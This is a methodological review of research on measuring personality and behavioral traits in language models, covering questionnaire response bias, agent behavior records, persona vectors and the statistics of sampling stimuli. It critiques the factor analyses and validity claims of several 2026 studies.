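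The figure of 81% to 90% depends on which models are in the sample. If the trait accounts for nine units of variance and bias for one, the bias share is 10%. In a sample whose standard deviation on the trait is one-sixth as large, the same amount of bias makes up 80%. Companies train their models to be helpful and polite, so such range restriction is likely, and the models in Meyer's study did cluster near the middle of each trait.

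But range restriction is only part of the explanation, because the bias itself was also larger in models than in humans. It averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. The result is less certain for the most capable models, because half of the open-weight models had at most 7.5 billion parameters and only ten of the 56 models were proprietary.

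A strong bias can also make a model's personality look ordinary. Sühr and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that gives the same answer to every item will score near the middle of a balanced scale. If it always answers 4 out of 5, the flipped items count as 2 and the average is 3, within the range of human averages (2.89 to 3.66).

### Three hundred statements written for AI

Many items in human questionnaires, such as those about parties, make little sense for a language model. Researchers who fail to find human traits in a model may therefore have asked about the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about how language models behave.

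The items covered 12 topics, including excessive refusal, hedging, apologies and unrequested detail. Each topic had 20 direct statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with a choice of four responses. Contreras gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, always in a new conversation. This produced about 258,000 answers, including those to a standard Big Five questionnaire.

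Contreras analyzed the 240 direct statements from the first 15 runs and kept five factors, and 100 of the statements each loaded clearly on one factor. A high Responsiveness score is supposed to mean that a model adapts to the user. Deference means staying within the request and withholding judgment, Guardedness means caution about possible misuse, Boldness means originality and confidence, and Verbosity means a tendency to add disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help. None of the five factors correlated reliably with a Big Five trait.

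| Factor | Statements | Alpha | Congruence between halves of the runs | Congruence without OpenAI's models | Correlation with human ratings of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | .972 | .976 | .977 | .18 |
| Deference | 26 | .974 | .973 | .975 | −.10 |
| Guardedness | 16 | .936 | .968 | .924 | −.14 |
| Boldness | 10 | .930 | .957 | .986 | .10 |
| Verbosity | 19 | .940 | .961 | .611 | .40 |

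Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors. Contreras attributes most of these to quirks of method and chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replicability and ease of interpretation. Repeated runs may also have inflated the number. The largest eigenvalue in the random tables would have been about 3.2 with 375 independent rows, one for each run of each model, and about 17 with 25 rows.

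### Every statement points the same way

The alphas in the table are high, but Meyer and colleagues also found values from 0.85 to 0.96 when models answered human scales with few or no reverse-keyed items. Contreras wrote about half of the statements in the reverse direction to avoid this problem, but in the published scoring key, all 100 retained statements belong to scales keyed in only one direction. A model scores high on Responsiveness or Deference by disagreeing with every statement on the scale, and on the other three scales by agreeing with every statement.

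In several cases this means giving the same answer to opposite statements. A model scores higher on Responsiveness if it rejects both "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and the claim that it follows instructions exactly as stated. It scores higher on Boldness if it agrees both that it states things "plainly without qualifying language" and that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. Gemma 3 27B scored lowest on Responsiveness because it rated the 29 statements 4.51 out of 5 on average, even though some contradict each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest because its average was 2.21.

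The name "Deference" also fits its scale poorly. Many of the scale's statements describe good behavior for an assistant, such as suggesting a better method or re-examining the evidence when a user objects. All 25 models agreed with these statements on average, and the most "deferential" models agreed less strongly.

The correlations between the scales also suggest a general tendency to agree. Responsiveness and Deference, both scored by disagreement, correlated 0.43. Responsiveness correlated −0.63 with Boldness, and Deference correlated −0.64 with Guardedness. In both negatively correlated pairs, agreement raises one score and lowers the other. But the remaining correlations were weak, including all those with Verbosity, so a general tendency to agree can't explain all five factors. The content of the statements also matters. Six of the 16 Guardedness statements are about refusing or distrusting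 requests, and most Verbosity statements describe adding something the user didn't ask for.

### What 30 runs can replicate

With only 25 models, two unrelated statements will correlate more strongly than ±0.4 about 5% of the time. The 240 statements form 28,680 pairs, so about 1,400 pairs would correlate this strongly by chance. In a table of random numbers with 25 rows and 240 columns, the first five components together account for about 30% of the variance. Contreras's five factors account for 31.2%. This comparison is rough, because Contreras analyzed separate runs, and random variation between runs lowers the percentage. Still, the 31.2% is weak evidence that the factors are real.

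Contreras relies mainly on replication. The factors from runs 1–15 matched those from runs 16–30 with congruence of at least .957, and analyzing each model's average answers gave nearly the same factors. But factors could replicate this well even if they reflected only coincidences among the 25 models. If every model had a fixed answer to each statement, chosen at random, both halves of the runs would contain the same answers and so produce the same factors.

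Replication over runs is still useful because it shows that the result does not come from random variation in the models' answers. A researcher has to change the models to learn whether the factors describe language models in general. Contreras took a step in this direction by repeating the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. At least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their original factor.

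Verbosity was the main exception. Without OpenAI's four models, its congruence fell to .61, far below .85, the usual minimum for fair similarity. One of those models, GPT-5.4 Nano, scored 3.72 standard deviations below the average on Verbosity, while the next lowest model was 1.50 below. GPT-5.4 Nano accounts for about 58% of the variance in the Verbosity scores, so the factor may largely describe how one small model differs from the rest.

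These congruence values are also somewhat inflated, because Contreras rotated each new solution to match the original as closely as possible. A measure that does not depend on rotation compares the two sets of five factors as a whole and gives their agreement in the direction where they differ most. It fell to 0.46 when Contreras left out OpenAI's models and to 0.59 when he left out only Kimi K2.5. Contreras therefore does not claim that the five factors are independent of the models in the study.

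### Scenarios and actual behavior

Contreras gave the models scenarios, each with a realistic request and four possible replies, and asked which reply they would be most likely to give. Contreras shuffled the replies each time so that a preference for one position could not affect the average score. If the direct statements and the scenarios measured the same tendencies, the models should have ranked similarly on both, but the average correlation between the two formats over the 12 topics was −.07.

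Five scenarios per topic may be too few for a reliable score, but the direct statements may be the bigger problem. Each topic had about as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed statements, so a habit of agreeing would largely cancel out in its score. Meyer and colleagues found that little consistency remained in models' answers to human scales balanced in this way. If that is true here, the direct scores could not have correlated strongly with anything, however good the scenarios were. Either way, a factor analysis of the scenarios could have given quite different traits.

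Contreras also compared the factor scores with behavior. The models answered 20 ordinary requests five times each. Three language models judged all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of them. Across models, the judges' ratings correlated .51 with the human ratings on average, so the judges and the people detected some of the same differences between models. The models' questionnaire answers correlated only .09 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scored about two standard deviations below average on Guardedness, but people rated its behavior as slightly more guarded than average.

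The human ratings were not very reliable, which limits how high these correlations could be. But even for Guardedness, the factor with the most reliable ratings, the correlation was −.14. The correlation for Verbosity was higher, at .40, though GPT-5.4 Nano was lowest on both measures and probably accounts for much of it. A model's Verbosity score hardly predicted how many words it wrote (.12).

On Responsiveness, the models' own answers correlated .53 with the AI judges' ratings and .18 with the human ratings. The difference was only just significant (*p* = .04), and Contreras did not correct for testing several factors. If the difference holds up, a researcher who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would think it worked much better than it does.

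### One component across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on topics including personality, emotion, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, based on its first factor or component, and then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second explained 12.0%. In a random table of the same size, the first component would explain about 8%.

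The 47.1% is a share of the variance in questionnaire scores, not in the answers. The two-stage method also makes a large common component more likely. If models differ in some general habit of responding, that habit is likely to dominate the first factor of many questionnaires. Keeping only the first factor of each then discards much of the topic-specific variation.

Plisiecki and colleagues named the component the "Pinocchio dimension" because models with high scores tended to agree with statements about feelings, sensations and other inner experiences. To check this, three psychology students rated 300 of the items on six properties without seeing how the models had answered. Items about inner life had somewhat higher correlations with the component (a standardized coefficient of 0.23 with the other five properties held constant). Social desirability had a stronger relationship in the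 opposite direction (−0.41), so models with high scores also tended to disagree with flattering statements, which the name doesn't reflect. Together, the six properties explained 22% of the variation between items.

The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. They selected the items on which models disagreed more when answering normally than when answering as a human, then averaged each model's normal answers to those items, giving more weight to items where this difference was larger. This average correlated .86 with the main component. This fits the idea that models differ in how readily they claim human experiences. But a habit of agreeing could produce the same correlation, because every item had a positive weight, which makes the average close to a measure of general agreement.

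Such a habit can't be the full explanation, because it would make nearly every item correlate positively with the component, and some of the strongest correlations, for items about impulsivity and loneliness, were negative. One of the 45 questionnaires, Gavagai, could help tell the two explanations apart. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) discuss it in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*. A strong correlation between Gavagai and the main component would suggest that models' response habits matter more than what the items are about.

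### The case for testing models' personality

One argument for giving models personality tests is that their answers are consistent. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Answers varied much less between runs of the same model than between models, and the researchers could identify a model from its answers.

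This shows that models have recognizable ways of answering, but not that they have the traits in the questionnaires' titles. Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable too, so a model's bias could also make it recognizable. Shao and colleagues describe the profiles as response tendencies, not human-like personality. The profiles also depended on language. Models tended to score higher on purity, loyalty and dominance in Chinese and higher on fairness and agreeableness in English.

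Shao and colleagues also could not obtain a valid answer for 13% of items. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and reached 36% for one extraversion scale. If a researcher drops every item that some model did not answer, the remaining items will underrepresent the topics on which models differ in how readily they describe themselves.

The best-known positive results come from Serapio-García and colleagues. According to Contreras's summary, they collected more than half a million answers to Big Five questionnaires from 18 models. For the largest models trained to follow instructions, trait scores correlated about .80 to .90 with established human benchmarks. When the researchers told a model to adopt a certain personality, the text it wrote changed in the expected way.

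These results would be very unlikely if the questionnaire measured only a habit of agreeing. They show that a capable model can play a personality consistently, both in a questionnaire and in other writing. But the differences between personas come from the researchers' instructions. If the instructions specify high or low levels of each Big Five trait, the personas will vary widely on those traits, and a factor analysis is likely to recover them. Meyer and colleagues studied how models differ without such instructions, so both results can be correct.

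Personas don't always produce the human factors. Sühr and colleagues used personas from Serapio-García's work but did not find the Big Five. They suggest that Serapio-García's 300-item questionnaire may be more reliable than their 60-item one, or that PaLM, the Google model in that work, may be better at imitating people. Meyer and colleagues also used a 300-item questionnaire, so length alone is not enough to produce the human factors when models answer without a persona.

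### Wrong statements or no traits?

These failures may have occurred because language models have traits of their own and researchers have used the wrong statements to measure them. If so, a scale with suitable statements should still work when half of them are reversed, and its scores should agree with responses to scenarios and with behavior. Contreras made a serious attempt to find such statements, but the resulting scales don't balance statements where agreement indicates the trait with statements where disagreement does, and only Verbosity had a sizable correlation with rated behavior.

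Habits of responding don't fully explain models' answers, because content also clearly affects which statements they accept, as the five factors and the negative correlations in Plisiecki's data show. Human raters and AI judges also often agreed about how models' behavior differed, which indicates that those differences are real. The evidence best fits the conclusion that models have some stable differences in behavior, but that asking them to rate their agreement with statements is a poor way to measure most of them.

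Contreras's public data could test this conclusion more directly. For each of the 12 topics, a researcher could average each model's answers to the forward-keyed statements and, separately, its answers to the reverse-keyed statements, then correlate the two averages across the 25 models. Positive correlations would mean that bias dominates even when the statements suit the models. Negative correlations would support the search for better statements and suggest that Contreras's scales became one-directional because of how the factor analysis grouped the items.

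Meyer and colleagues also suggest keeping the wording of every statement but reversing the response scale for half of them, so that 1 means "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree". They have not yet tried this method. It would separate a preference for high or low numbers from the effect of the statements' content. It would not remove a preference for the word "agree", so researchers would still need reverse-keyed statements.

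## How tasks and filters shape the traits found in observed behavior

Researchers can avoid questionnaires by recording what models do. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of agents at work. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. From these records, the researchers derived six traits, including planfulness and talkativeness. To do so, they had to choose which runs to keep, which features to compute, which features to discard and which to analyze together.

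### From recorded runs to features

The runs came from 21 public benchmarks, which Zhao and colleagues sorted into 12 kinds of task, such as software engineering, dialogue and security. They removed runs that were too short or involved several agents, and dropped 49 models that appeared in only one kind of task. They then drew at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). This left 27,803 runs from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

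The sample draws on 21 benchmarks, but its variety is limited because 51% of the final runs came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. GAIA, the largest source of raw runs, supplied only 90 of the final runs. Terminal-Bench tasks also appear in six of the 12 categories. If a model behaves similarly in "science" and "security", this may be partly because many tasks in both categories take place on a command line.

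Each run then became a row of 318 numbers. For the 211 functional features, a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled short quotes from every step with one of ten kinds of behavior, such as planning, reasoning or executing. These features record how often each behavior occurs, which behaviors occur in the same step, which follow which, and when in the run they occur. The other 107 features are linguistic and come from LIWC-22, a program that measures the use of word categories such as pronouns, negations and polite words.

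Many of the functional features are near-copies of each other. For example, one feature is the share of labels that are planning, three more are that share in the early, middle and late parts of the run, and ten are the chances that planning follows each of the ten behaviors. If a model planned in 60% of its steps regardless of what came before, all ten chances would be 60%. Any behavior whose frequency differs reliably between models therefore has enough features to form a factor.

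The labels are also uncertain. In a check of 56 steps, GPT-OSS-120B marked planning in 22 and a human annotator marked it in 11. For reasoning, the counts were 18 and 8. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.30 overall. The check was small, but the disagreement matters because planning and reasoning are the behaviors behind both functional traits.

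### Adjusting for task and harness

A harness that asks for a plan before every command will make any model look planful. To remove such effects, Zhao and colleagues discarded harnesses that had run only one model and fitted this equation to each feature:

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the feature's value in run $i$, and $\mu$ is a constant. The terms $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the effects of the run's task, harness and model, and $e_i$ is the residual. The researchers subtracted the estimated task and harness effects and kept the rest. They included the model term because, without it, the estimated effect of a harness used mostly by one model would include that model's habits.

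The equation gives each harness the same effect on every model. If a harness makes Claude models plan more but has no effect on Gemini models, the adjustment subtracts an average effect from both, and some of the difference in planning will still look like a trait of the models.

### Three filters

Zhao and colleagues wanted to exclude behaviors that look like traits by accident, so they kept a feature only if it passed three tests.

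The first was stability. They randomly split the runs for each model and task into two halves, averaged the feature in each half, and computed the correlation $r$ between the halves across all combinations of model and task. Each half contains only half of the runs, so they corrected the result upward:

$$\rho_{\text{stab}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The second was consistency across tasks. If $\bar y_{mt}$ is the average for model $m$ on task $t$, and $P$ is the set of task pairs with at least four models in common, then

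$$\rho_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(s,t)\in P} \mathrm{corr}_m(\bar y_{ms}, \bar y_{mt})$$

The third was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance between runs that comes from differences between models:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

| Filter | Minimum | Reason for the minimum | Features left of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
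| Stability | 0.70 | Conventional minimum for reliability | 179 |
| Consistency | 0.30 | Human behavior rarely correlates more strongly across situations | 118 |
| Differences between models | 0.10 | A medium effect by convention, and most features were near zero | 79 |

Filtering left 31 of the 211 functional features and 48 of the 107 linguistic ones. Even these are hard to predict in a single run from knowing the model. The share of planning, for example, had an intraclass correlation of 0.24, so about three quarters of its variation was between runs of the same model.

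### What the filters build in

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agent behavior has a stable structure that belongs to the model and holds across tasks. The second filter settles part of this in advance. Suppose a model's average on a task is the sum of a general tendency $g_m$ and a tendency specific to that task, $s_{mt}$. Apart from noise, the correlation between two tasks is then

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

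A minimum of 0.30 removes every feature for which the general tendency accounts for less than 30% of this variance, so factors calculated from the remaining features will describe general tendencies. If a model reliably plans in software tasks and improvises in conversation, and other models do the reverse, then planning versus improvising passes the first filter but fails the second. Of the 179 stable features, 61 failed the second filter.

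However, the procedure could have rejected every feature, and about two thirds of the stable features were also consistent across tasks. This is better evidence for general tendencies than the later factor analysis. The retained features can also show how models rank and which tendencies go together, but not how much of agents' behavior is general, because the researchers removed the behavior that was not general.

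Passing the filters doesn't establish what caused a difference between models either. The features draw only on text the model produced, including its reasoning where the record contains it. OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning of o3 or its main GPT-5 models, so these models may appear to plan less because less of their planning is on record. That difference would still pass the filters, because it would be stable, consistent across tasks and different between models. GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini did have the lowest planfulness scores. But OpenAI's two open-weight models, whose reasoning is available, also scored more than one standard deviation below average, so missing text is probably not the whole explanation.

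### Six traits, or fewer

Zhao and colleagues analyzed the model averages separately for the functional and linguistic features, using principal axis factoring, parallel analysis and varimax rotation.

| Factor | Family | What high scorers do | Variance in its family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Functional | State a plan at almost every step | 43% |
| Deliberate | Functional | Analyze each result before acting | 35% |
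| Talkative | Linguistic | Write full sentences rather than terse notes | 28% |
| Responsible | Linguistic | Use "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | 19% |
| Energetic | Linguistic | Narrate their own checking, with words like "great" | 17% |
| Absolutist | Linguistic | Use many words like "not", "never" and "always" | 7% |

The two functional factors look almost equally important because rotation spread a general factor across both, as it did with the statements about smoking. Judging from the published loadings, one factor accounted for about 70% of the variance before rotation and the second for about 8%. Every feature has the same sign on both rotated factors, so a researcher could equally describe the result as one broad tendency to plan and analyze in writing, plus a smaller contrast between planning and analyzing.

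The factor names also imply more than the features support. "Responsible" is largely a factor of polite and collaborative words. Two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, account for more than a third of the variance in its scores. The scores correlated −0.68 with release date, so the factor partly describes how models' writing has changed. The names matter when the researchers compare the factors with the Big Five, for instance by matching Energetic to extraversion, where the correlation was 0.07. Like Contreras, they found only weak links between self-reports and behavior, but a poor match between the paired concepts could also weaken those links.

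### Actions and words in separate tables

The researchers kept two families of features because psychologists have traditionally inferred traits both from what people do and from the words they use. This is a good reason to measure both, but it gives less support for analyzing them separately. With separate tables, no factor can include both a way of acting and a way of writing, even if the two always occur together. A practical argument for smaller tables is that a combined one would have 79 columns and at most 80 rows.

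In a rough check using the published factor scores, Deliberate and Talkative correlate at about 0.6 across 69 of the models, although one comes from actions and the other from words. A joint analysis might therefore have found a factor that spans both. Six models from 2024 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2.5, Qwen2.5-72B and three versions of Llama 3) produce much of this correlation. Without them, it falls to about 0.3, which is another case of a correlation being stronger when old and new models are combined.

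The link may also come from the labeling. GPT-OSS-120B labeled quotes from the same text that LIWC-22 analyzed, and it may detect reasoning more readily in full sentences than in terse notes. Human labels for a few hundred steps from talkative and terse models would show whether talkative models really analyze more.

### Leaving out one kind of task

Zhao and colleagues tested their result by removing each of the 12 kinds of task in turn and repeating the adjustment, the filters and the factor analysis. The set of surviving features changed only moderately. Its overlap with the original set (the share of features in either set that were in both) averaged 87% for functional features and 94% for linguistic ones. Removing science tasks had the largest effect, reducing the overlap to 71% and 77%.

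| Factor | Average congruence with the original | Lowest congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | .99 | .97 |
| Deliberate | .99 | .97 |
| Talkative | .97 | .89 |
| Responsible | .97 | .93 |
| Energetic | .93 | .86 |
| Absolutist | .91 | .61, and no match in one analysis |

Both functional factors appeared in every analysis. The linguistic features produced four factors in only six of the 12 analyses and between three and six in the others. The Absolutist factor had no match when the researchers left out dialogue, so its average congruence of .91 excludes that case. Its congruence was .61 without software engineering and .76 without science.

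High congruence is easier to reach here than it seems. Planful and Deliberate have a congruence of 0.79 with each other because their loadings have the same signs. Each repeated analysis also shared most of its data with the original. For example, removing software engineering took out 5,332 runs but left about 81% of the total. Repeating the analysis without one category gives good evidence that no single kind of task creates the two functional factors. But Terminal-Bench tasks remain in the other categories, so removing whole benchmarks would be a stricter test.

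The published scores also list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a release date in its name and once without. These are almost certainly the same model. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five of the factors, but on Absolutist they score 2.38 and −0.66, about three standard deviations apart. One pair isn't conclusive, but together with the unstable loadings it suggests that Absolutist scores depend heavily on which tasks and harnesses are in a model's data.

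### Scenarios written to fit a trait

Public records contain whatever tasks the benchmark designers chose. Researchers can instead write situations for a particular purpose. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called STAR. The method starts with 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. A language model turns the usable statements into requests for advice, such as whether to book a bargain trip before checking one's savings. Each request has two possible actions, one that fits the original statement and one that opposes it.

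Only 155 statements remained after this step. The researchers dropped those about bodily reactions ("I sweat when anxious"), abilities such as detecting lies, and things that happen to a person, such as being taken advantage of, because none of these can be turned into advice. They reworded the rest, such as "I try to put myself in his shoes", as recommendations to other people. The traits have the same names as before, but they now describe what a model advises. A model that recommends booking the trip won't necessarily act impulsively when it runs commands itself.

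The 155 statements yielded 2,480 scenarios. Three people reviewed each one, and 2,262 passed. Reviewers were good at catching mismatches. They rejected 87% of the scenarios that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong statements, compared with 8% in the ordinary process. But the four traits were fixed in advance, and the main analysis averages the scenarios within each trait, so it could not show whether, say, assertiveness at work and assertiveness among friends are separate tendencies.

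The prompt also required models to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences. Without this rule, most models tended to say that both options were possible. Taubenfeld and colleagues reasonably wanted to know which way a model leans when a user insists on an answer, but the rule means their study cannot measure hedging, which may be one of the more noticeable ways models' behavior differs.

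The scenarios did show that models often give the same advice where people disagree, a pattern that the filters used by Zhao and colleagues would tend to remove. When people split evenly between the two actions, repeated answers from the same model agreed more than 91% of the time on average, and answers from ten different models agreed at least 83% of the time. A scenario on which nearly all models agree has little variance between models, so it would probably fail the third filter, and it would contribute little to a factor analysis. Yet agreement among models on a question that divides people is an important fact about how they behave.

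### Dimensions borrowed from fictional characters

*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) uses six dimensions that earlier work had derived from ratings of 2,000 fictional characters rather than models. These include Fool versus Hero, Angel versus Demon, and Brute versus Geek. Each of 22 models rated itself from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "emotional" and "logical", and the researchers then placed the models on the six dimensions.

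The dimensions were set in advance, so the 22 models could not distort them, which is an advantage with such a small sample. But the method can describe models only by traits that vary among fictional characters. If models vary in how often they refuse harmless requests and film characters do not, that difference will hardly affect the six scores. Reporting how much of each model's profile the six dimensions reproduce would show how much the method misses.

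Prama and colleagues compared the self-ratings with known failures: claimed precision with hallucination (confidently stating false information), claimed kindness with sycophancy, and claimed obedience with failures in agent tasks. This comparison can expose an exaggerated self-description, but it measures traits poorly, because a model can be precise most of the time and still hallucinate. A fairer comparison would use a sample of ordinary behavior that includes successes.

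### Directions inside the network

The same dependence on stimuli appears when researchers look inside a model. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait, researchers prompt the model to express the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations:

$$v_t = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x\in D_t^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x\in D_t^-} h(x)$$

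This formula, given in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), defines the persona vector $v_t$ for trait $t$. Here $h(x)$ is the average activation over response $x$, $D_t^+$ contains the responses that express the trait, and $D_t^-$ contains those that do not. A researcher with vectors for many traits or roles can run a principal component analysis on them.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote a list of 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", with another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and averaged the activations for each role. The first component of these averages ran from fantastical characters to roles like "reviewer" and "evaluator", and the models' default Assistant character was close to one end. They then repeated the procedure with 240 traits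 instead of roles.

| Prompts | Models | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 roles | Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Collective to individual |
| 240 traits | Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 | Calm to reactive, or agreeable to antagonistic | Analytical to intuitive |
| 385 trait scales | Qwen 2.5 7B | Intellectual competence | Warmth |

The first component is similar for roles and traits, since calm and conscientious traits also suit an assistant. The second is quite different, although the models are the same. "Swarm", "hive" and "egregore" (a kind of group mind) are at the collective end of the role component, which a researcher who hadn't thought of such roles could hardly have found. In Llama, it took 19 components to explain 70% of the variance for roles and seven for traits, while in Gemma it took four for both.

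Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete. They take the small number of components as a sign that they have captured the important ones, but it shows only that a few components can summarize the roles on the list. Their experiments give stronger evidence that the Assistant direction affects behavior. When they stopped activations from moving too far from the Assistant end, harmful responses to one kind of attack fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of ability did not drop. Other directions might work as well, however. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and says it is not "canonical or unique".

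The last row of the table comes from Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They took their scales from the survey of fictional characters that Prama and colleagues also used, and had the model play characters at each end of a scale. The first two components explained 37% and 22% of the variance. The relations among the model's trait vectors correlated at 0.77 with those in human ratings.

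Part of this match may come from the prompts. For each scale, Geng and colleagues had the model imitate the characters that people had rated highest and lowest. If people consider the same character both kind and warm, the model imitates that character for both traits, which makes the two vectors more alike. When the researchers used prompts without character names on 220 of the scales, the correlation fell from 0.775 to 0.635, so most of the match does not depend on the names.

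Studies that use different personas find different components. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) included personas for refusal, Chinese and Indian culture, emoji and capital letters. Its three main components concerned how far the persona constrains behavior, how strongly the model adheres to an identity, and style. The style component ran between emoji and capital letters, so it could not have appeared if the study had not prompted for both.

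Even a simple count of the traits a model expresses depends on which traits are tested. Zeng and colleagues sorted 53 traits by whether a model already expresses them strongly without any steering. Qwen3-8B did so for all nine traits for agents, such as "resourceful" and "collaborative", but for only three of the 19 general traits, a group that included "evil", "angry" and "sycophantic". It also did so for six of the 17 traits for clinicians, all of them among the seven that a psychologist had judged desirable. A researcher would therefore find nearly every trait expressed by default or nearly every trait dormant, depending on whether the list contained mostly desirable or mostly undesirable traits.

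## How to test whether dimensions hold for new stimuli

Any list of traits, capacities or benchmarks is a selection from a larger possible set. Psychologists have good methods for judging how far results from a sample of people apply to other people, and since the 1940s some have argued that researchers should treat stimuli the same way. Most of their work concerns average effects, such as how credible jurors find child witnesses, so factors need additional tests.

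### Stimuli as a sample

Brunswik proposed representative design to correct the double standard of sampling people carefully but not situations. In this approach, researchers sample situations from the environment their conclusion is about, much as they sample people from a population. A representative study of chatbots would sample real conversations with them, so common requests would appear more often than rare ones.

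In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark put a similar argument in statistical terms. Suppose people recognize 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. An ordinary significance test checks whether other people would show the same difference with those 40 words. To draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, a researcher must also allow for the chance that these 20 nouns were unusually easy. Statisticians call the words a fixed effect if the conclusion covers only the words in the study, and a random effect if those words stand for a larger set.

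Treating a random effect as fixed can produce many false positives. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with words and found that tests allowing for variation among only the people, or only the words, could in extreme cases give false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

Wells and Windschitl describe how this problem led to contradictory results in research on whether jurors consider children less credible than adults. Some studies found that they do, some found the opposite, and some found no difference. Most had shown jurors one child and one adult reading the same script. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. So the earlier studies had mostly measured whether one particular child was more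 convincing than one particular adult.

A study with a single stimulus per category can find the reverse of a real difference. Wells and Windschitl calculate that if adults are more credible than children on average but half of the two ranges overlap, a randomly chosen child has a 10.7% chance of being more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Adding jurors makes the reversed result more likely to be statistically significant.

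### Why more people cannot replace more stimuli

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how much pain people think robots can feel. If $n_p$ people each rate $n_s$ robots, the variance of the overall average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n_p}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_pn_s}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance among people, $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance among robots, and $\sigma_{ps}^2$ is the variance from people's disagreements about particular robots, plus noise. The middle term does not contain $n_p$, so adding people does not reduce it. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100, and the standard deviations are 20 among people, 10 among robots and 20 for disagreements and noise. If 2,000 people rate one robot, the standard error is 10 points. If 50 people each rate the same 20 robots, it is 3.7 points, with half as many ratings.

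In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation among people and among stimuli in one analysis. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), they work out what this means for statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real difference. They consider studies in which everyone rates two kinds of target, say robots and chatbots, and the true difference is half a standard deviation. The table gives the power that their formulas imply for an unlimited number of participants.

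| Targets in total | Targets account for 10% of variance | Targets account for 30% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 0.5 | About 0.2 |
| 32 | About 0.99 | About 0.7 |

With eight varied targets, even a study with a million participants would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets. They point out that researchers can also raise power by making the targets more alike, such as by editing out facial hair, but that the conclusion then covers only targets of that kind. The young actors in gray T-shirts from the research on faces are an example of such similar targets.

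The same reasoning applies to replication. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using a new but comparable set of stimuli, often a larger one. Repeating Gray's study with the same 13 characters tested whether the result holds for other people, but not whether it holds for other characters.

### How far the criticism goes

Tal Yarkoni's article on a "generalizability crisis" in psychology extends the argument from stimuli to tasks and research sites. Yarkoni mainly argues that researchers draw conclusions about broad categories but use statistical models that support conclusions only about the conditions they tested. The article drew 38 published commentaries. In *Replies to commentaries on the generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) addresses three questions from the commentaries: how serious the problems are, whether generalizability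 is the most productive way to think about them, and what psychologists should do.

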